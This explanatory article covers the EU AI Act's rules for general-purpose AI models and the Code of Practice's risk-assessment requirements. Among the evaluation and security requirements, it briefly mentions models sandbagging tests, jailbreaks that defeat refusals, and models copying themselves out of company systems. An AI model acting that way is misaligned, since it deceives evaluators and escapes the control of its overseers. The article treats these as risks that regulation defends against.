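# Harmonised standards and codes of practice as reference points for general-purpose AI risk assessment

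## What are harmonised standards and codes of practice for general-purpose AI?

Harmonised standards and codes of practice are documents that set out in detail how a company can meet a duty that European Union law states only in general terms. For general-purpose AI, that law is the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and can be built into many different products; the language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. The Act regulates these models separately from finished AI systems, such as a program that sorts CVs or scores exams. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists the chapter on models among the changes that Parliament and the member states then made. Carey's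 *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) traces that chapter to the release of ChatGPT during the legislative process.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires a risk assessment for the most capable models. The provider (the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market) must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The article does not name any protocols or tools. It also does not specify which dangers to test for, how hard testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability, how much risk is too much, or whether anyone outside the company should check the assessment.

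Gaps of this kind are normal in EU product law. The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's usual scheme for product safety, in which the statute sets the required result and a technical standard supplies a way to reach it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a legal requirement for an AI system to be robust means little in practice until someone attaches test suites, a list of faults to test for, and criteria for passing. Without a shared standard, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and every inspector would have to judge that proof from scratch.

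The scheme relies on engineers already agreeing on how to measure what a standard covers, and for AI they often don't. Bisconti and Galisai list the reasons: the same model can give different outputs to the same input, benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and developers keep updating models after release. A test suitable for a standard has to give similar results in different laboratories but also leave room for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

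### The duties, and the models they cover

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to meet duties on documentation and copyright. Providers must keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Carey observes that many developers already supplied extensive documentation, so little of this was new to the industry. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties under certain conditions.

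Article 55 imposes additional obligations only on providers of models with systemic risk, and open-source models are not exempt. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. The risk assessment must cover risks that arise from developing the model, before its release, as well as from selling and using it.

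In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means a risk specific to the most capable models, with significant effects on the EU market that can spread at scale through the products built on them. Those effects can come from the model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. This definition could cover nearly any large social harm, whereas in finance the term refers to a failure that cascades from one institution to the next until the whole system breaks down.

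The rule for identifying models with systemic risk is much more precise. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The European Commission can also place a model in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps. The Commission estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros, and has said that only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk.

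The 10^25 threshold still applies. The EU first amended the AI Act in July 2026, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, and Article 51 directs it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make the threshold out of date. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can also overcome the presumption if it persuades the Commission that the model's specific characteristics keep it out of the class.

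Carey criticises the Act for treating systemic risk in models as all or nothing, when it applies a graded approach to AI systems. Carey's larger complaint is that "systemic risk" is a placeholder for what nobody yet knows about these models, and that the Act leaves the companies that build them to fill it in. That seems right of Article 55 alone. How far it holds in practice depends on the texts that supplement the article, because a detailed text can leave the provider fewer of those choices.

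### Four kinds of supplementary text

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The recognised bodies are CEN, CENELEC (which covers electrical technology) and ETSI (telecommunications). JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards for the AI Act. The Commission then checks whether each standard reflects the law accurately, as its *General FAQ* on AI standards explains. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Publication gives the standard its legal effect, called the presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume a provider that meets the standard also meets the legal duties it covers, unless they can show otherwise.

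JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's in-house research centre, explains that a standard can support the presumption of conformity only if it contains requirements that a provider can either meet or fail, not just recommendations. The standard must also match the Act's purpose. Existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act aims to protect the people whom AI might harm. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, whose goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires. Being certified to such a standard therefore does not show that a company meets its duties under EU law.

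No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's standing 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk AI systems but not the duties on models. The first standard from that request, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had still not requested any standard on general-purpose models by then.

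In the meantime, providers can use a code of practice, a voluntary document drawn up at EU level that sets out how they can meet their duties under the Act. The EU AI Act's *Article 56 Codes of practice* tasks the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, with encouraging and facilitating such codes. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) in a process that the AI Office ran, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter, which describes how to assess and manage systemic risk, corresponds to Article 55. A provider that signs the Code, or one of its chapters, is a signatory.

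The Commission also issues guidelines explaining how it interprets the Act. For general-purpose AI, these mostly determine whether a company falls under the rules and offer little help with assessing risk. Under the main test in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, so a provider can easily have the duties in Article 53 and none of those in Article 55.

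Common specifications are technical specifications that the Commission can adopt as a fallback when standardisation fails. They are binding legislation of a lower rank and carry a presumption of conformity, much as a cited standard does. The Commission can adopt them only under the conditions reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 41* page. It must first have requested a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, paid too little attention to fundamental rights, or delivered something that did not match the request. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable time. Since the Commission has never requested a standard for general-purpose models, it cannot currently adopt common specifications for them.

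Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider of a model with systemic risk can show that it complies in two ways. It can rely on the Code, as Article 55 allows, or satisfy the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

### The institutions and the timetable

The Act treats the AI Office and the Commission as the same body in law, so a reference to one is a reference to the other. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the preamble to the 2026 European Union amendment confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. The member states have representatives on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board. Under the amendment, the Commission now decides whether a code of practice covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

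CEN and CENELEC work through national standards bodies and are not EU institutions. An expert who wants to help write an AI standard applies to the body in their own country. The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so it covers OpenAI and Google in the United States as well as Mistral in France.

The duties arrived in stages.

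| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For the first year, providers had legal duties but could not be fined for breaking them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* gives the deadline for older models.

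The 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the harmonised standards for those systems were late. Lawmakers gave providers of general-purpose models no such extension, although those models have no harmonised standard.

### Box-ticking and substantive assessment

A provider can follow a text such as the Code by box-ticking or by making a substantive assessment. Box-ticking means producing the documents or carrying out the steps that the text lists without finding out how large the risk is, or without letting the answer affect any decision. In a substantive assessment, the provider could conclude that the model should not be released, and that conclusion would change its decision.

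The paperwork may look much the same in either case, which makes the difference hard for a regulator to see. The way people write AI standards adds to the difficulty. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard cannot set pass marks that make sense for every use of AI, so it must focus on processes and the form of the evidence. The JRC likewise expects standards to let providers choose their safety measures, though it wants them to prove by testing that the measures work. A company can follow a process faithfully and learn nothing from it. Carey sees a related danger in the Act itself, which is that people may treat a model as safe merely because its provider has complied.

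To assess the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a provider decides beforehand which test result would stop the release, has experts try hard to produce that result, and holds the model back if they succeed. A provider that just runs a published biology quiz on the model, files the score and releases the model on the date it had already announced has completed a formality without assessing the risk.

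## What does the EU code ask a provider to do when it assesses risk?

A provider that follows the Safety and Security chapter decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, assesses how much its model poses, and releases the model only if the risk stays within that limit. The chapter divides this work into ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and gives technical detail in four appendices. *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces the full text with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, which helps explain why complying with it takes so much staff, time and money.

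The chapter is exact about deadlines, records, access for outsiders and computer security, but much less specific about how to measure a risk and how much risk is acceptable. On those points a signatory usually has to do what is "appropriate" or at least "state of the art". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, meaning what providers of such models currently accept as best. The required standard therefore rises as the field improves, without changes to the Code, but a provider can't look up the current standard.

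### The Framework

A signatory first writes its Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and manage systemic risk across all its models. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

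The core of the Framework is a set of systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk defined in advance, and an explanation of how the provider will use them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. For each tier, the provider outlines the safeguards it would need once a model reaches that tier. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the provider has to give its assumptions. The provider can use the forecast to estimate how long it has to build the safeguards for the next tier.

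The Framework must also disclose whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, has a say in whether a model goes ahead. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample Framework with example wording and blanks to fill in, and its headings closely follow the chapter. The template can save a company weeks of drafting, but the company still has to define the tiers and give its reasons for them.

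Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk within the company into overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management is adequate. The chapter describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research or products own the risks those activities create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their management of those risks and cannot also run research or products. Internal audit checks the whole arrangement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this allocation of roles as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying.

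Once a model is on the market, the provider reviews its Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate. The provider checks whether the procedures suit the models it expects to have over the next year, and whether it has followed them. It has to list each departure and the reason for it.

### Timing of the assessment

The chapter requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. In the meantime, the provider runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it has chosen and justified in the Framework. It might run a set of hacking tasks each time it doubles the computation used for training, or whenever it gives the model a new tool. These tests don't have to meet the quality standard for full evaluations, but if the results are worrying, the provider must test more widely or start a full assessment. *The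 science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), an article on how much testing a given risk justifies, notes that its approach matches this step up from light tests to fuller ones.

The full assessment is due only by release, so a company that uses a new model internally for months beforehand may rely on the light tests during that time, unless the results show that more assessment is needed. The chapter sets no maximum interval between trigger points, and if they are far apart, the model could gain a dangerous ability between them without anyone noticing.

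### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is for:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables an attack or accident involving such weapons or materials, for example by putting one within reach of people who previously lacked the skill.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
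- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each target.

Even if a provider believes its model is harmless in one of these respects, it still has to assess that risk and show its assessment.

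To identify any other systemic risks, Measure 2.1 requires the provider to compile a list of risks that covers every kind of harm named in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The provider must draw on examples that include major accidents, discrimination, harm to public mental health, the concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. It must then examine the nature and likely sources of each risk on the list and decide which ones are systemic.

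An important part of that definition is the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. For instance, a provider could argue that small and old image generators already produce sexual images without consent, so the harm, however serious, is not specific to its new model. Speed, irreversibility and the power of a few people to cause great damage also count towards treating a risk as systemic, but the chapter assigns them no weights.

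*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the four named risks as a compromise reached during drafting between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. But the article notes that the named risks hardly touch on fundamental rights, except in part of the entry on manipulation. The compromise looks lopsided in practice, because every signatory has to assess the risk of a biological attack but has to assess discrimination in full only if it concludes from its own search that discrimination by its model is a systemic risk.

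In its search, the provider must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission's scientific panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The chapter gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. That network of government bodies has since changed its name and completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

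For each identified risk, the provider then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a criminal gang with modest skills using the model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. Measure 2.2 lets the provider decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. This choice greatly affects the later testing, because testers have to match the skills of the attackers in the scenarios. If the provider writes only about amateurs, its testers need only test at an amateur's level.

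### Analysing each risk

The analysis has five parts. The provider collects background information, evaluates the model, models the risk, estimates the risk, and keeps monitoring after release. It may have to go back and forth between these parts.

The chapter uses "model-independent information" to mean background evidence that doesn't come from any particular model. Suggested sources include published research, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews, and surveys of people the model might affect. To work out how much a model adds to the risk of a cyberattack, for example, the provider would need to know how often attacks of that kind succeed today. The breadth and depth of the search should again be appropriate to the risk.

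Model evaluations test what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and surroundings enable it to do, and what effects it has. Measure 3.2 lists methods but requires no particular one. They include question sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, simulations and red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing. The list also includes human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, so that researchers can study it. Whichever methods the provider chooses, part of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers might find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

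The provider uses risk modelling to connect test results to real-world harm, tracing the steps in each scenario from the model's output to the damage. How much a test score matters can depend heavily on which steps the model helps with. Even a mediocre model can greatly increase the risk if it helps with the one step that used to stop most attackers. But if the hardest step in an attack is getting a person into a locked building, a model that writes excellent malicious code adds little.

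To estimate a risk, the provider states the probability and severity of the harm. Measure 3.4 requires state-of-the-art methods but allows the estimate to take almost any form. A provider can give numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros, place the risk on a grid such as "unlikely" by "high impact", or just call it "moderate". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists quantitative risk indicators among the Code's requirements, but the final text doesn't require them. The same paper criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into effective risk management. That criticism is fair for estimation, because two companies could both report a "moderate" risk and have in mind probabilities that differ tenfold.

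The provider also has discretion over how it combines quantitative results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks under the four named risks and evaluated 18 models. When they combined the results by worst case instead of by average, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. The chapter doesn't prescribe either method, but it requires the provider to hand over all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, so the AI Office could redo the calculation itself.

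### The standard for evaluations

Appendix 3 sets the standard for evaluations in a full assessment, starting with scientific rigour. An evaluation needs internal validity, meaning the result is accurate for the test setting. Large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping the test questions out of the training data help achieve this. The evaluation also needs external validity, meaning the result is a fair guide to how the model will behave outside the test. It must also be reproducible, so that other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The glossary gives examples of how to show each quality but sets no minimum sample size or maximum error.

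The appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, the technical work of bringing out the full range of a model's abilities. A test can miss a dangerous ability because the testers didn't try hard enough, or because the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly (sandbagging). The provider must minimise both problems, for example by giving the model more computing time and better tools, improving the prompts, or fine-tuning it (training it further for the task).

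At a minimum, testers must be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be, and they must test the model with the kind of software and tools its users are likely to give it. If a capable attacker would connect the model to hacking software and let it run for hours, the testers must do the same. Running a published biology quiz on the model would not be enough on its own.

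If a provider relies on safeguards to justify releasing a model, it must test them against deliberate attempts to defeat them. One common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The more the provider relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test it.

Under Appendix 3, suitable qualifications for testers include a doctorate relevant to the risk, three years of work in a directly relevant field, or having designed a widely used evaluation. Testers need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal computations, its written-out reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power, and engineers who can fix bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of suitable testing time for most risks and methods, so a provider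 with a good reason could allow less.

Even so, providers have a lot of discretion in how they assess risk. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also says that companies have mostly tested for ordinary public release and paid less consistent attention to other settings, such as programmes that give selected users special access. The lack of comparability is a gap in the Code, which prescribes no common test. The inconsistent attention to special access seems to be more a failure to apply the Code, since its glossary's definition of a model already includes versions with few or no safeguards.

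### Independent external evaluators

For each systemic risk, the provider must have both its own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate the model. The outsiders need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential business information they need to see. The provider must give them the same adequate access, information, time and resources as its internal team. It may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of their tests without their express permission.

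The requirement to use external evaluators has two exceptions. A provider doesn't need them for a risk on which its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. It also doesn't need them if it searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days), promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the AI Office how it met the conditions for the exception.

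The glossary defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. People who do this work have asked for more precise conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, argues that outsiders who assess an AI company from within should have full editorial control, and that the company should not own them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The Code's definition could cover all of this, but it doesn't settle when an evaluator that earns much of its income from one provider becomes financially dependent on it. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports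 that the AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence.

A provider can release a model that external evaluators have warned about if it can justify doing so, but it must tell the AI Office whether and how their input informed its decision.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Companies often release smaller or cheaper versions of models they have already assessed, and repeating the full assessment for each one would teach them little. Appendix 2 therefore allows lighter treatment of a model that poses no more of a particular risk than a "safe reference model".

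A reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with its report received by the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The provider must have detailed knowledge of the model, which it is presumed to have if the model is its own. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The provider then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different scenario for the risk. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities related to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error or a small gain that doesn't materially raise the risk. The provider also must not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. It must include a safety margin for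 measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

The provider of a qualifying model does not need external evaluators for that risk, before release or for monitoring afterwards, and does not have to publish a summary of its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

The weakness is that a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. The comparison may then show only that a new model is no worse than one nobody assessed to this standard. The condition about "other reasonable grounds" limits this problem. A new model at the frontier would score too high to qualify anyway, so the provision matters most for the many models just behind the frontier.

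### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A substantive assessment must be able to change the decision to release a model, which Commitment 4 governs. For each of the four named risks, the provider must define tiers based on what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as risk estimates or the model's tendency to misbehave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the provider can use different criteria if tiers don't suit.

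The provider also explains how it will use the tiers and justifies why this keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. No measure specifies how likely a given harm can be before it becomes unacceptable, so the provider sets that limit, argues for it, and judges its own model against it.

When it applies the limit, the provider must include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, the tests having missed something, and people getting around the safeguards. The chapter doesn't give a formula or a minimum for the margin.

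An invented example shows how much can depend on the margin. Suppose that a certain class of cyberattack has a 2% chance of succeeding in any given year. Tests suggest that the model would multiply that chance by 1.5, but the evidence is thin, and any multiplier from 1.1 to 3 is plausible. The provider's Framework places the tier limit at a yearly chance of 4%. (Since tiers must rest on capabilities, the Framework would also have to specify which test results correspond to that figure.)

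| Estimate of the model's effect | Multiplier | Yearly chance of success | Compared with the 4% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 1.1 | 2.2% | Below |
| Central | 1.5 | 3% | Below |
| Upper end | 3 | 6% | Above |

The model reaches the limit at a multiplier of 2, which is well inside the plausible range. One provider might set its margin at half a percentage point and release the model because the central estimate of 3% is below 3.5%. Another might require the whole plausible range to stay below 4% and hold the model back. The two providers would make different decisions from the same test results and the same limit because they chose different margins.

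The smaller margin is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, which requires the margin to take account of uncertainty in the assessment. Half a point covers little of the three-point gap between the central and upper estimates. But a regulator who objected would have to argue that the margin is not "appropriate", because the chapter sets no figure that the provider has failed to meet.

More testing might narrow the range to between 1.3 and 1.8. The yearly chance would then be between 2.6% and 3.6%, and both providers could release the model. But testing could also raise the estimate, since testers who try harder often find abilities that earlier tests missed. The starting figure matters just as much. If the true chance without the model were 3% instead of 2%, the central estimate would be 4.5%, and the model would fail even without a margin.

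Signatories to the code must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why they consider the risk acceptable, including their safety margins. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their assessment so that they can show them on request. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing are decisions in their own right, and that providers don't have to disclose them as such. This goes too far for signatories, but Martino Lena is right that the criteria are largely the providers' own, which makes them hard to compare.

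The code sets much firmer rules for what follows the decision than for how to make it. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that they soon will be, it must withhold the model, restrict it or take it off the market, as necessary. Before proceeding, it must also add safeguards and then repeat the identification, the analysis and the decision. In the invented example, the stricter provider would need safeguards that lower the upper multiplier from 3 to below 2.

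### Safeguards

Commitment 5 covers safeguards on the model's behaviour, which the chapter calls safety mitigations. They must be able to withstand deliberate attack, given how the provider plans to release the model. The release plan matters for models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can retrain such a model to remove its refusals. The chapter gives examples of safeguards but makes none of them compulsory. They include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access first to vetted users.

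Commitment 6, on protection against theft and unauthorised access, is much more prescriptive. The provider must specify which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The provider must also guard against insiders, including AI models as well as staff, because a model could try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

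Appendix 4 lists specific protections, including multi-factor authentication, a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a review at least every six months of who and what has access. A provider can depart from the list only if it achieves the same objectives by other means. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

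The two commitments differ because security engineers have had decades to agree on methods such as file encryption, while there is no comparable agreement on how to stop a language model from helping with a cyberattack.

### The Model Report

The provider sets out its assessment of a particular model in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office must normally have by the time the model goes on the market. The central part is the justification for proceeding, including the safety margins and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. A provider might say, for example, that its justification depends on the model having no access to certain tools. If a customer later connected those tools, the provider would find it hard to claim that the justification still holds.

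The report must also describe how the provider looked for risks beyond the named four, its risk estimates, and how each evaluation worked. For every relevant evaluation, the provider supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection makes it harder to show only reassuring cases. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which lets the AI Office see how much the provider relies on those safeguards.

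The provider also includes reports from external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. It describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

No measure requires the provider to wait for the AI Office's approval before release. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the provider has supplied an interim version with its justification for proceeding. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

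### After release

The provider keeps monitoring the model for as long as it is on the market. It gathers information on what the model can do and how people use it, through user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, or searches of public forums for signs of misuse. A provider that also runs products built on the model must monitor the model inside those products.

The provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, to the same version with the fewest safeguards, and to the written-out reasoning of both where it exists. The chapter does not specify how many evaluators are adequate. The provider must publish its criteria for selecting them and may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules of conduct. It can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally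 necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

If the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release, it must repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report. A new tool, a change in how people use the model or a better evaluation method can each be enough. If the provider plans a change to the model that would have this effect, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the provider will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

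Serious incidents have the tightest deadlines in the chapter, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

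The same deadlines apply when the provider only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving it. Incidents and near misses, including those involving another company's similar model, can also be grounds for the provider to reassess the risks and decide again whether its model should stay on the market.

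## What is the legal effect of following a code or a standard?

Following a standard or a code mainly changes what the provider and the Commission each have to prove. A provider that meets a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the Code gains only a recognised way of arguing that it complies. One that does neither has the same duties, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In all three cases, the Commission can still demand documents, test the model and impose a fine.

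Articles 40, 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act govern the legal effect of following a code or a standard. Article 53(4) applies to the documentation and copyright duties of all providers, and Article 55(2) repeats it almost word for word for the duties on systemic risk.

| Route | What the provider has to show | What the Commission has to show to establish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | That it meets the standard | That the provider does not meet the standard or the standard does not cover the duty, and the duty is unmet; or that the duty is unmet despite the standard |
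| The Code | That it follows the Code, as evidence that it meets the duty | That the duty is unmet, with no presumption to overcome |
| Alternative adequate means | What it does instead, and why that is adequate | That the provider's methods do not meet the duty |

### Harmonised standards

Under Article 40, the presumption of conformity applies to a model that conforms to all or part of a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the Official Journal. The provider only has to show, for example with test records, that it did what the standard requires. It does not have to explain why the standard's method satisfies the Act.

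The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the duty in question. If a future standard dealt with protecting a model's parameters against theft, a provider that met it could claim the presumption for cybersecurity but would still have to prove that it had evaluated the model properly. Harmonised standards usually include an annex that matches their clauses to the legal requirements, which makes coverage easier to check.

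Since no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, nobody has yet tried to rebut this presumption. The Commission could remove it by showing that the provider did not meet the standard or that the standard does not cover the duty, but it would then still have to show that the provider did not meet the duty. It could also accept that the provider met a standard covering the duty and prove that the provider fell short of the Act anyway. That would probably get easier as the standard aged, because Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and a standard's test methods may be obsolete within a few years.

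If a harmonised standard is flawed, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it under the EU's general law on standardisation. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal, which ends the presumption of conformity for everyone who relied on the flawed part.

A presumption of conformity also doesn't guarantee that a model can stay on the market. Article 82 expressly lets authorities act against a high-risk AI system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The chapter on models has no identical rule, but Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards when its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Article 93 doesn't require a breach, so a provider could have a complete defence to a fine and still have to change its model.

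### The Code

Until a harmonised standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice to "demonstrate compliance" with their duties. A signatory shows the Commission what the Code requires and what the signatory did, as evidence that it has met Article 55. The Commission can accept that evidence or investigate further.

Some commentators describe a stronger effect. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, states that regulators "will assume" that a company has met its duties under the Act if it follows the Code. That would in effect be a presumption of conformity.

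According to the Code's statement of objectives, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Code could still create a presumption of compliance that the Commission can rebut, because a rebuttable presumption isn't conclusive evidence either.

The Act's wording is better evidence. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) each deal with codes in one sentence and harmonised standards in the next, and only the sentence on standards contains the words "presumption of conformity". Lawmakers could easily have used the same words for codes if they had wanted them to have the same effect. The preamble to the 2026 European Union amendment states explicitly that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A preamble is not binding, but it is good evidence of what lawmakers meant,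 and none of the articles on codes contradicts it.

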